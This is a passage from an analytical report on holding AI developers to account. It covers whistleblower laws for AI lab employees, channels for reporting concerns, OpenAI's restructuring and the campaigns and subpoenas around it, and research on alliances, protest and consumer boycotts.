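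OpenAI had already granted most of the first request. Luders's two costs may explain why it gave in so easily. By its own account, the company had never used its power to cancel equity, so it lost little by giving that power up, while each day of bad publicity made it harder to recruit the researchers it needed. The last request would have required a much larger concession, because an employee would sometimes have decided when to publish the company's secrets.

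In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. An SEC rule bars companies from obstructing reports of possible securities law violations. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

### The law at the end of 2026

Which law applies depends on where an employee works, what the job is, and what the employee wants to report.

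| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected violations of the law | Managers, government agencies |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 | Managers, state attorney general, federal authorities |
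| New York's general law | Current and former employees, some contractors | Suspected violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or security weaknesses | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
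| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer, authorities, the public in some circumstances |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, promoted it as protecting "whistleblowers at leading AI labs" in his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. An earlier version covered employees and contractors of large developers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). An engineer who maintains the company's computers and notices that someone has switched off the monitoring may not be covered.

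Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press investigation *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for the narrowing. Winshell reported that Wiener himself could not recall key details of the amendments when asked at a public event.

The risk must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that lawsuits will be longer and more expensive because the law lacks clear definitions and doesn't provide compensatory and punitive damages.

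These criticisms are fair, but the engineer still has some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the new law extends California's general whistleblower law, which covers all industries and employees. An engineer with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 should therefore be protected under the general law. The engineer is unprotected only when the danger breaks no law.

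The federal bill would fill much of that gap. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let an employee who reasonably believed that a developer had failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger tell a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the employee, pay twice the lost wages and cover legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. But the bill offers no reward for reporting, which may matter given what Dyck and his co-authors found in healthcare.

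Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November 2026. Its Republican sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November.

In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill stalled in the Senate in July over military action involving Iran and the overall level of funding, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Lawmakers were still negotiating the final text at the end of November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add restrictions on chip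 exports. If neither bill passes with these protections before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again. Democrats, several of whom were original co-sponsors, will control both chambers in the new Congress.

New York moved faster. On 17 September its attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. She named no company, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). On 17 November she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, including the RAISE Act, which from January 2027 will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) links the unit to her appeal to whistleblowers. But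 the unit was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

The portal may have an effect even if few people use it. Legal advice published by Mondaq is that AI companies should expect more complaints, train managers not to retaliate, and check that employees have a meaningful way to raise concerns internally. However, the attorney general can take a company to court only for breaking the law, so she may have no power to act on a report of a danger that is lawful.

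The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and since August 2026 the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. They can go to an authority without telling their employer first. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a practice that is lawful in most American states may be a violation in Europe. The directive probably would not help an employee dismissed in San Francisco.

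British law may be more useful to Google DeepMind's London staff. It protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information shows a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. It also voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent such a disclosure. The lifelong ban on criticism that Steinhorn described could still deter people who did not know this.

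### Choosing whom to tell

Suppose a researcher in California learns that her company is about to release a model without a test that its published safety plan requires.

Her manager might be able to restore the test the same day. California's general law protects her report, because skipping the test may violate SB 53. But if the manager decided to skip the test, he can ignore her report, and he knows it came from her. She should keep a dated note of what she told him. Taking confidential files home would be riskier, since it could give the company a lawful reason to dismiss her.

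Insiders can also use an internal reporting line or go to the board, which can overrule the chief executive. SB 53 requires large developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, though this may be partly because better-run companies encourage people to report.

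Employees who bypass their managers can anger them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company gave him a formal warning after he sent board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI later dismissed him, saying he had leaked information, and denied that his concerns had led to it.

A regulator can demand documents and take the company to court. California exempts SB 53 whistleblower reports from its public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that financial enforcement actions involving a whistleblower led to larger penalties and longer prison sentences, which suggests that regulators make good use of insiders. But the researcher may wait a long time for a result, and the model could be on sale by then.

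Reporting to the SEC became a more realistic option for Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares in November. If the company misled shareholders about its testing, an employee who reported this could seek protection under laws written for financial fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that one of these laws, the Dodd-Frank Act, protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager has to rely on other laws.

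Legislators can question executives publicly and change the law, but an individual legislator can't order a developer to run a test. William Saunders, who had signed the 2024 letter, told a Senate subcommittee that September that OpenAI had gone long periods with security weaknesses that would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass controls and steal its most advanced models. His protection would have been uncertain if he had still worked there. The federal bill would cover disclosures to Congress, and under New York's law, legislatures are already among the public bodies that employees can tell.

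Journalists have no formal authority over a developer, but they can reach its customers, recruits and regulators at once. Vox got OpenAI to change its exit terms within days. But American law protects researchers least when they go to the press. A federal law shields people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but it does not cover disclosures to newspapers. The federal bill does not protect disclosures to the press either. AIWI, an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to protect them when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The EU directive already has a similar rule.

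Most whistleblowers raise their concerns internally first. The SEC has reported that roughly four in five of the employees to whom it gave awards had done so. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem and makes a later disclosure look more reasonable. Under New York law, employees are generally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions for imminent danger and likely destruction of evidence, when starting with a manager would be a mistake.

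### Retaliation that is hard to prove

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that other employees notice this.

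When an employer dismisses someone who raised a concern, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissal was retaliation. Employers do dismiss people for misconduct, and raising a concern should not make someone impossible to dismiss, so the result often depends on who has to prove what. Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that employees suing under a financial law with the same test don't have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

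The test helps only people the law covers. A consumer product's risk to children would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however serious it was. The federal bill's broader wording might cover it.

An employer can also punish someone without dismissing them, for example by moving them off an important project or withdrawing their access to an unreleased model. Each decision can have an innocent explanation. Even an employee who wins a retaliation claim may wait years, and by then may have lost touch with a field that changes every few months. AIWI proposes letting courts step in as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

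### Mistaken reports and legitimate secrets

Insiders can be wrong. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with the company's LaMDA model to support his belief that it was sentient. He had edited several sessions together, and most researchers rejected his conclusion. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Whistleblower laws usually protect a reasonable belief that turns out to be mistaken, because few people would report anything if protection depended on being right.

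A disclosure can also mislead even when every document in it is genuine. Suppose a model fails two of its developer's 40 safety tests, and the developer fixes both problems and repeats the tests successfully. An employee who saw only the first round could leak the two alarming results in good faith. The company might be unable to answer fully without publishing details of the tests, which would help others cheat on them. A regulator who can ask for all 40 results is better placed than a newspaper to judge such a leak.

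Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. If an employee publishes a weakness in the system that guards a model's weights, a thief may use it before the company can fix it. Instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon are dangerous whoever publishes them. Security researchers deal with a similar problem by telling the company first and publishing after a set period, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed the fault. The signatories of the 2024 letter also accepted that trade secrets needed protection.

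A company can abuse this argument by labelling anything embarrassing as a security matter. But an insider can often report the problem without revealing the secret. For example, an insider can tell a regulator that the company skipped a test without explaining how the test works. The insider can also give the date of the decision and the title of the document that records it, so that the regulator can demand the document.

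## Winning stronger allies

An insider who tells a regulator which document to ask for is relying on the regulator's power to get it. Groups with no inside information can also rely on someone else's power. If a group can't change an organisation's conduct itself, it can look for someone who can and give that person a reason to act.

### Widening the conflict

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider opened *The Semisovereign People* (1960) with a fight between a soldier and a policeman in a Harlem hotel in 1943. A crowd joined in, and the riot injured hundreds of people. He thought that bystanders often decide political disputes too. Newcomers rarely divide equally between the sides, so each one can change who is winning. The side that would win if nobody else took part therefore has every reason to keep the dispute private, while the other side has little to lose by inviting people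 in.

Schattschneider wrote that "it is the weak who want to socialize conflict", meaning to draw more people into it. A large company can recruit bystanders too, so business does not always have less of an advantage once more groups join a dispute. Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka, who quote Schattschneider in *’If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd’*, note that researchers often assume it does.

Protest is one way to bring bystanders in. Lipsky (1968), in *Protest as a Political Resource*, argued that relatively powerless groups have little to bargain with, so they try to activate people whose opinion the target values. He called these people the target's reference publics. The process has four steps:

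1. The group does something unusual enough for journalists to cover.
2. The coverage reaches the target's reference publics, such as voters or donors.
3. Some of them put pressure on the target, for reasons of their own.
4. The target offers the protesters something to relieve that pressure.

Lipsky's main case was the Harlem rent strikes of 1963 and 1964, in which tenants withheld rent from landlords who left their buildings unheated and full of rats. Press coverage embarrassed the city government, which announced new housing measures, but the strikers saw few lasting repairs. Officials were responding to the reference publics, who could be satisfied by an announcement and then lose interest.

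Protest leaders also have to satisfy their members, journalists, third parties and the target at the same time. A fierce speech may keep the members loyal and attract press coverage but frighten the third parties. Lipsky distinguished protest from an alliance, in which the third party shares enough of the group's aims to plan with it.

Keck and Sikkink described an indirect route that they called the boomerang. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarises it as a local-international-local pattern. When a government blocks local activists, they contact international organisations. Those organisations win over foreign governments or international institutions, which then press the activists' own government.

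In the late 1970s, relatives of people whom Argentina's military government had abducted could get no help from the country's courts, so they and local human rights groups sent evidence abroad. In 1978 the United States held up export credits for a hydroelectric project, and released them after Argentina agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visit. The commission came in 1979, after the military government had killed most of its victims.

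The higher authority can also be in the group's own country. A group that fails to win support in Congress can go to a state government, or to the European Union if the developer sells its models there.

### What each ally can do

The judgements in this table are rough, but they show how much potential allies differ.

| Ally | What it can make a developer do | Usual speed | What it tends to want |
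|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Little, unless they control votes or the developer needs new money | Months to years | Returns |
| Courts | Pay damages, hand over evidence, stop or undo a transaction | Years, though an emergency order can take days | A claimant with the right to sue, in time |
| State attorneys general | Produce documents, defend a lawsuit, change a transaction they could block | Weeks for a subpoena, a year or more for a settlement | A strong legal case, credit with voters, benefits for the state |
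| Legislators | Testify, obey a new law | Months to years | Votes, publicity, a workable draft |
| Professional bodies | Little, unless its staff need a licence | Years | Standing for the profession |
| Rival firms | Nothing directly, but they can pay for lawsuits and lobbying | Fast | A weaker competitor |

A professional body is powerful where people need its approval to work. The American Board of Anesthesiology announced in 2010 that it could revoke the certification of members who took part in executions by lethal injection, which gave anaesthetists a strong reason to refuse. AI engineers need no certificate to train a model, so a computing society could condemn a release without stopping anyone from working on it.

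State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, can demand information that campaigners would never get by asking. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to appear with documents and written responses for an investigation under the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

Courts can grant the largest remedies, but they may never decide the question a group cares about. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit. He asked for $150 billion in damages, to be paid to a charitable trust, and for OpenAI to unwind its for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, 21 months after he filed his federal complaint, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust (Michigan Public, 2026).

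### Investors

Investors who raise concerns in private sometimes get results. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied 2,152 attempts by one large institutional investor to change the conduct of 613 American public companies between 1999 and 2009. The attempts concerned environmental and social issues and how the companies were run. About 18 per cent succeeded, after a year and a half on average. Over the year after a successful attempt, the company's shares returned about 7 percentage points more than those of similar-sized companies. Unsuccessful attempts had no clear effect on returns.

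Attempts were more likely to succeed when a company cared about its reputation and had the capacity to make the change. On environmental and social issues, it also helped if several investors acted together. The returns are useful to a campaigner who has to convince a pension fund that raising a safety concern won't cost its members money. But they don't prove that the changes paid for themselves, since companies that agreed may already have been improving. The campaigner should also tell the fund that more than four in five attempts failed.

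When persuasion fails, shareholders can vote. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board because much larger shareholders supported it. The fund had argued that Exxon's neglect of the energy transition was bad for returns as well as for the climate.

That route does not work where the founders control the votes. Alphabet's founders have just over half of the votes because their shares carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta. In 2019 a proposal for an independent chair at Facebook failed even though roughly two-thirds of the votes from outside shareholders supported it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors, so shareholders elect only the rest.

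At OpenAI, shareholders other than the controlling nonprofit can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), written on behalf of a campaign by lawyers, AI experts and former employees, analyses the 2025 restructuring that set these rules. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the shares. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 90 per cent of the other shares would have to support it. The nonprofit would also appoint the replacement for any director removed.

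Investors have more leverage before they invest, though they may use that leverage against the campaigners. OpenAI used to cap investors' profits and reserve anything above the cap for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) cites reports that recent investors made their funding conditional on removing the cap.

### How AIDS activists changed drug testing

Some groups make allies of the experts who advise their target. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how AIDS activists did this. ACT UP formed in New York in 1987, the year the United States approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. Trials of other drugs were slow, excluded many patients and often gave half the participants a placebo. The activists wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, to move faster, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which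 funds trials, to design them differently.

AIDS activists protested, most famously outside the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, but they also studied the science. Many started with the written plan for one trial and learned the statistics or virology they needed to understand it. Iris Long, a chemist, taught other activists. Mark Harrington, who had no scientific training, compiled a glossary of the terms he didn't know.

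Epstein found four reasons why scientists began to take the activists seriously. The activists had learned the scientific language, could claim to represent patients, combined ethical arguments with scientific ones, and took sides in disputes that researchers were already having. Many researchers, for instance, wanted trials in which participants took no other drugs. Activists answered that people at risk of a fatal pneumonia would take preventive drugs anyway and hide it, so banning other drugs was cruel and would also spoil the data. Some statisticians already preferred trials that resembled ordinary medical practice, and they now had allies who could make the case in public.

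The researchers also needed the patients. A trial fails if too few people enrol or if participants break the rules. Some patients were having their pills analysed to find out whether they were taking a placebo. In Emerson's terms, the scientists depended on people whom the activists could influence.

In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, supported a "parallel track" that gave experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Activists soon gained seats on the committees of the government's main network for AIDS trials. In 1991 the FDA approved a second drug, ddI, largely because it improved patients' immune cell counts, without waiting for proof that it prolonged their lives. Conservatives who wanted weaker drug regulation in general had also supported faster approval.

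The AIDS movement then divided. Members who had become experts spent much of their time with officials, and other members felt that the experts no longer spoke for women, poorer patients or people of colour. Some members proposed suspending meetings with government scientists. In 1992 many of the New York treatment experts left ACT UP and set up the Treatment Action Group.

They disagreed about the science too. In 1993 a large European trial found that giving AZT early raised cell counts but had no lasting benefit for survival, which cast doubt on the evidence that had speeded up approvals. The following year the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to require a large trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it. Other activists objected that patients would die waiting.

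AI safety researchers outside the developers have less to learn than these activists did, because many already know the science. But they lack the activists' influence over something the experts needed, since a developer can usually train and sell a model without outside researchers.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's critics found an ally with real authority because OpenAI began, in 2015, as a Delaware nonprofit. From 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business. Directors of such a company have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have kept a stake and done charitable work, but lost control of the business.

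Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, but an attorney general can. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. To restructure, OpenAI needed both of them not to object, and it was in a hurry because half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the change.

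Two groups of critics approached them with different demands. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of about 60 nonprofits and labour advocates, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (San Francisco Foundation, 2025) asked him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the nonprofit's assets, and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when it made health providers that became for-profit companies fund independent foundations. The petition was a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

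Two weeks later, Not For Private Gain published its open letter to both attorneys general. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. The Associated Press counted ten former employees and three Nobel laureates. The signatories wanted the attorneys general to demand an explanation from OpenAI and keep the nonprofit in control. Unlike the petition, which would have taken the assets away from OpenAI's board, the letter would have left that board in charge of the company.

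On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) answered the petition by telling Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". Jennings said that she and Bonta had prompted the change. She had begun her review in October 2024, after reading news of the plan, so neither the petition nor the letter led to the review, though they may have affected what she and Bonta asked for.

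Both attorneys general accepted a revised plan in late October 2025. The main terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) were:

- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
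- The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
- The company reports publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit gives Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California.

Set against what the critics had asked for, the result was mixed.

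| Demand | Made in | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring | Petition and letter | Not met: it went ahead in a different form |
| Value the nonprofit's assets in full | Petition | Partly met: Delaware hired a financial adviser, but OpenAI did not disclose all the terms |
| Move the assets to an independent nonprofit | Petition | Not met: all but one of the directors sat on both boards |
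| Keep the nonprofit in control | Letter | Partly met: it has the final say on safety and appoints directors, but does not run the business |
| Keep the cap on investors' profits | Letter | Not met |
| Let the nonprofit govern any AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Letter | Not met, apart from its powers over safety |

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission. It doubted that directors who sat on both boards would use the nonprofit's powers against the company. It also noted that the safety committee's full powers appeared only in an unpublished document. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that other critics thought the deal had many gaps.

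The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, compared with the $30 billion that newspapers had reported in January. Musk may deserve some of the credit, because in February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which made the lower figure hard to defend.

In May 2026 the petitioners' coalition asked Bonta to reopen the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) lists requests for an independent valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public and a review of whether the nonprofit's board is independent enough. The coalition argued that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. The argument was well chosen because Bonta had agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing material.

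### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also use the courts to widen a conflict. In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits said the demands were far too broad and were meant to intimidate them.

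*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that Encode received a subpoena from OpenAI and that its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another in his own name. In an account quoted in *OpenAI #15* (thezvi), Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, the California safety bill that Encode supported. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, had to produce its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena.

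OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas because competitors might be funding or coordinating its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said they were meant to uncover conflicts of interest and that using a sheriff's deputy to serve them was standard, according to The Decoder. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on aligning it with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, told reporters that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", The Decoder reported.

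OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. He was a rich competitor, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring. But a list of donors would have answered the question, and Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. The requests for correspondence with lawmakers about a separate bill are much harder to explain as a search for Musk's money. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small group has to pay lawyers to respond to such requests, and people who write to it in confidence may stop.

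### What allies cost

When campaigners share a cause with a rival firm, other people attribute the firm's motives to them. Meta also raised concerns with Bonta's office about OpenAI's plan, according to a Los Angeles Times story in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. Bonta kept his distance from Musk, refusing an application by Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, for permission to sue on the state's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). His office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A year later, OpenAI asked the California and Delaware attorneys general to investigate Musk himself, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported.

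Allies also change what a group's campaign demands. Emerson's experiments suggested that the least dependent member of a coalition gets the most out of it, and Bonta needed the petitioners less than they needed him. Under the first term of his agreement, OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, which was not a main demand of either the petition or the letter. Asianet Newsable cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sam Altman's assurances about staying helped win approval. The pledge was good for the state's economy, and it also helped the critics a little, because Bonta can more easily supervise a company based in California.

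Sometimes the stronger partner chooses the cause. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international organisations start when they can't change an international policy, reversing the usual order, in which local activists first ask for help. Local people may then end up representing a demand they didn't help write.

Funders can have the same effect without giving an order. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a foundation's money helped to move the NAACP, the leading American civil rights organisation, away from its campaign against lynching and towards education in the 1920s and 1930s. The work on education eventually led to the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools, but it may not have been what members most wanted at the time.

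OpenAI's critics may soon face this problem too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has become the largest nonprofit in the United States, and that other charities worry about its independence. The foundation has announced $25 billion for health and for protecting society against risks from AI, on top of an earlier $50 million for nonprofits. An AI safety group that takes a grant from it will depend on money whose value rises with OpenAI's share price. The group could reduce that dependence by limiting any one funder to a small part of its budget and publishing who pays for what. A subpoena would then also reveal less that wasn't already public.

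## Boycotts, protest and disruption

A group that has no willing ally, or can't wait for one, can try to make an organisation lose more by continuing its present conduct. Boycotts, pickets and occupations all raise what Luders called the disruption cost.

### Market disruption and mediated disruption

The sociologist Brayden King, in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), distinguished two ways activists disrupt companies. In market disruption, they make it harder for a company to earn or raise money, for example by persuading customers to stop buying. In mediated disruption, they damage its image through a third party, usually the news media. Mediated disruption resembles the process Lipsky described, with customers, staff and investors as the target's reference publics.

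A boycott can therefore work even if few people stop buying. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney over its poor record of hiring Latino executives. Disney's sales stayed strong, but local politicians endorsed the boycott and national newspapers kept reporting it. The coverage pushed Disney's share price about 3.5 per cent below its expected level. Disney then announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior posts, and the coalition ended the boycott.

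King collected boycotts of listed American companies that began between 1990 and 2005 and were reported in at least one of five national newspapers. He found 133 boycotts with 189 targets, of which he could analyse 177. He used the previous 239 trading days to estimate how each target's shares would normally have moved with the market, then compared this with their movement on the day the boycott was announced and the day after. On average, the shares ended up 0.46 per cent below the expected level. Results varied so much between targets (the standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points) that an organiser could not predict much from this average.

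King measured mediated disruption by counting further newspaper articles about each boycott over the next six months, stopping if the company conceded. Most boycotts received very little coverage, with an average of 0.59 articles and a maximum of six.

The table shows which features made a clear difference. A concession here means the company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands within the six months.

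| Feature | Share price at the start | Later newspaper coverage | Chance of a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal organisation as sponsor | No clear effect | More | Lower for small organisations than for large ones |
| Public demonstration | No clear effect | More | Not tested |
| Celebrity support | No clear effect | More | Higher |
| Large company | Fell further | More | No clear effect |
| Company with plenty of cash | Fell less | No clear effect | Higher |
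| Company with high debt | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Company near the top of *Fortune*'s reputation ranking | Fell less | More | No clear effect |
| Several companies targeted at once | No clear effect | No clear effect | Lower |

Investors' first reaction to a boycott depended on which company the boycotters had chosen, and nothing the boycotters did made a clear difference to it. They had more influence over coverage. Boycotts by large organisations received over ten times as many further articles as those by informal groups, and a celebrity's support multiplied the number by almost four. Coverage then affected investors. When a new article appeared, the share price fell by about 0.7 percentage points more for each earlier article.

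Companies conceded more often when a boycott received more media coverage, whether or not the coverage was favourable to the company. The subject of the boycott, such as the environment or working conditions, had no clear effect on the company's share price or on concessions.

### How often boycotts win

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, cites earlier studies, including his own, which estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. He used boycotts from the same newspapers and years to study why some companies give in. He expected companies to be more likely to concede if their sales or reputation had recently declined, and the results supported his model. Media attention also made a concession more likely, especially from companies whose reputation had already fallen.

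A company with a good reputation can expect a few bad stories to be forgotten, but if its reputation is already falling, the same stories reinforce people's doubts, and its managers may already be looking for something to change. Falling sales should have a similar effect, because losing more customers would do the company more harm. Companies with plenty of cash also conceded more often, which is consistent with this because, although the boycott hurt them less, they could more easily afford the concession.

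The figure of a quarter covers only boycotts that national newspapers reported, so it would mislead anyone planning a boycott. Suppose activists start 1,000 boycotts, newspapers report 100 of them, and 25 of those win a concession. If 2 per cent of the other 900 also win one, the success rate for all boycotts is about 4 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions. King corrected for activists boycotting some companies more than others, and his results hardly changed. But he did this by comparing boycotted companies with other large companies, which doesn't account for the boycotts that newspapers didn't report.

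The easiest victories are missing too, because a company that gives in to a private threat never faces a boycott. This creates a bias in the other direction. A promise made within six months also does not show that the company changed its conduct.

In 2007 King and Sarah Soule published a similar study of protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. Share prices fell by roughly 0.4 to 1 per cent around a protest. They fell more when the protest concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers covered it heavily. They fell less when the company had already received a lot of coverage, presumably because investors had other information to go on. Prices also fell more when investors learned something unexpected about the company from the protest. Investors in a well-known AI developer would probably learn little from a protest that they hadn't already read.

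In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon and colleagues (2016) compared wider campaigns by activist organisations against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany success. Widespread protest helped when the target was highly visible, and when the government supported the activists or the media scrutinised the company heavily. Several different combinations of conditions were associated with success, and several with failure. The findings fit the evidence on allies and suggest that protest alone is a poor plan against a company few people have heard of.

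### Politicians keep their distance

A boycott can hurt a company politically even if the company concedes nothing. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, studied donations to American election candidates from companies' political action committees, which raise the money from staff and shareholders. After a boycott, a company's committee gave less than those of companies that had not been boycotted, and politicians returned a larger share of its donations.

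The refunds are the more persuasive result because campaigns are expensive and candidates dislike returning money. McDonnell and Werner attribute them to associative risk, a politician's fear of being damaged by a connection with an unpopular company. Their later paper, summarised in Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*, found that government contracts and invitations to testify in Congress also declined after boycotts. The paper used both as measures of how close politicians were to a company.

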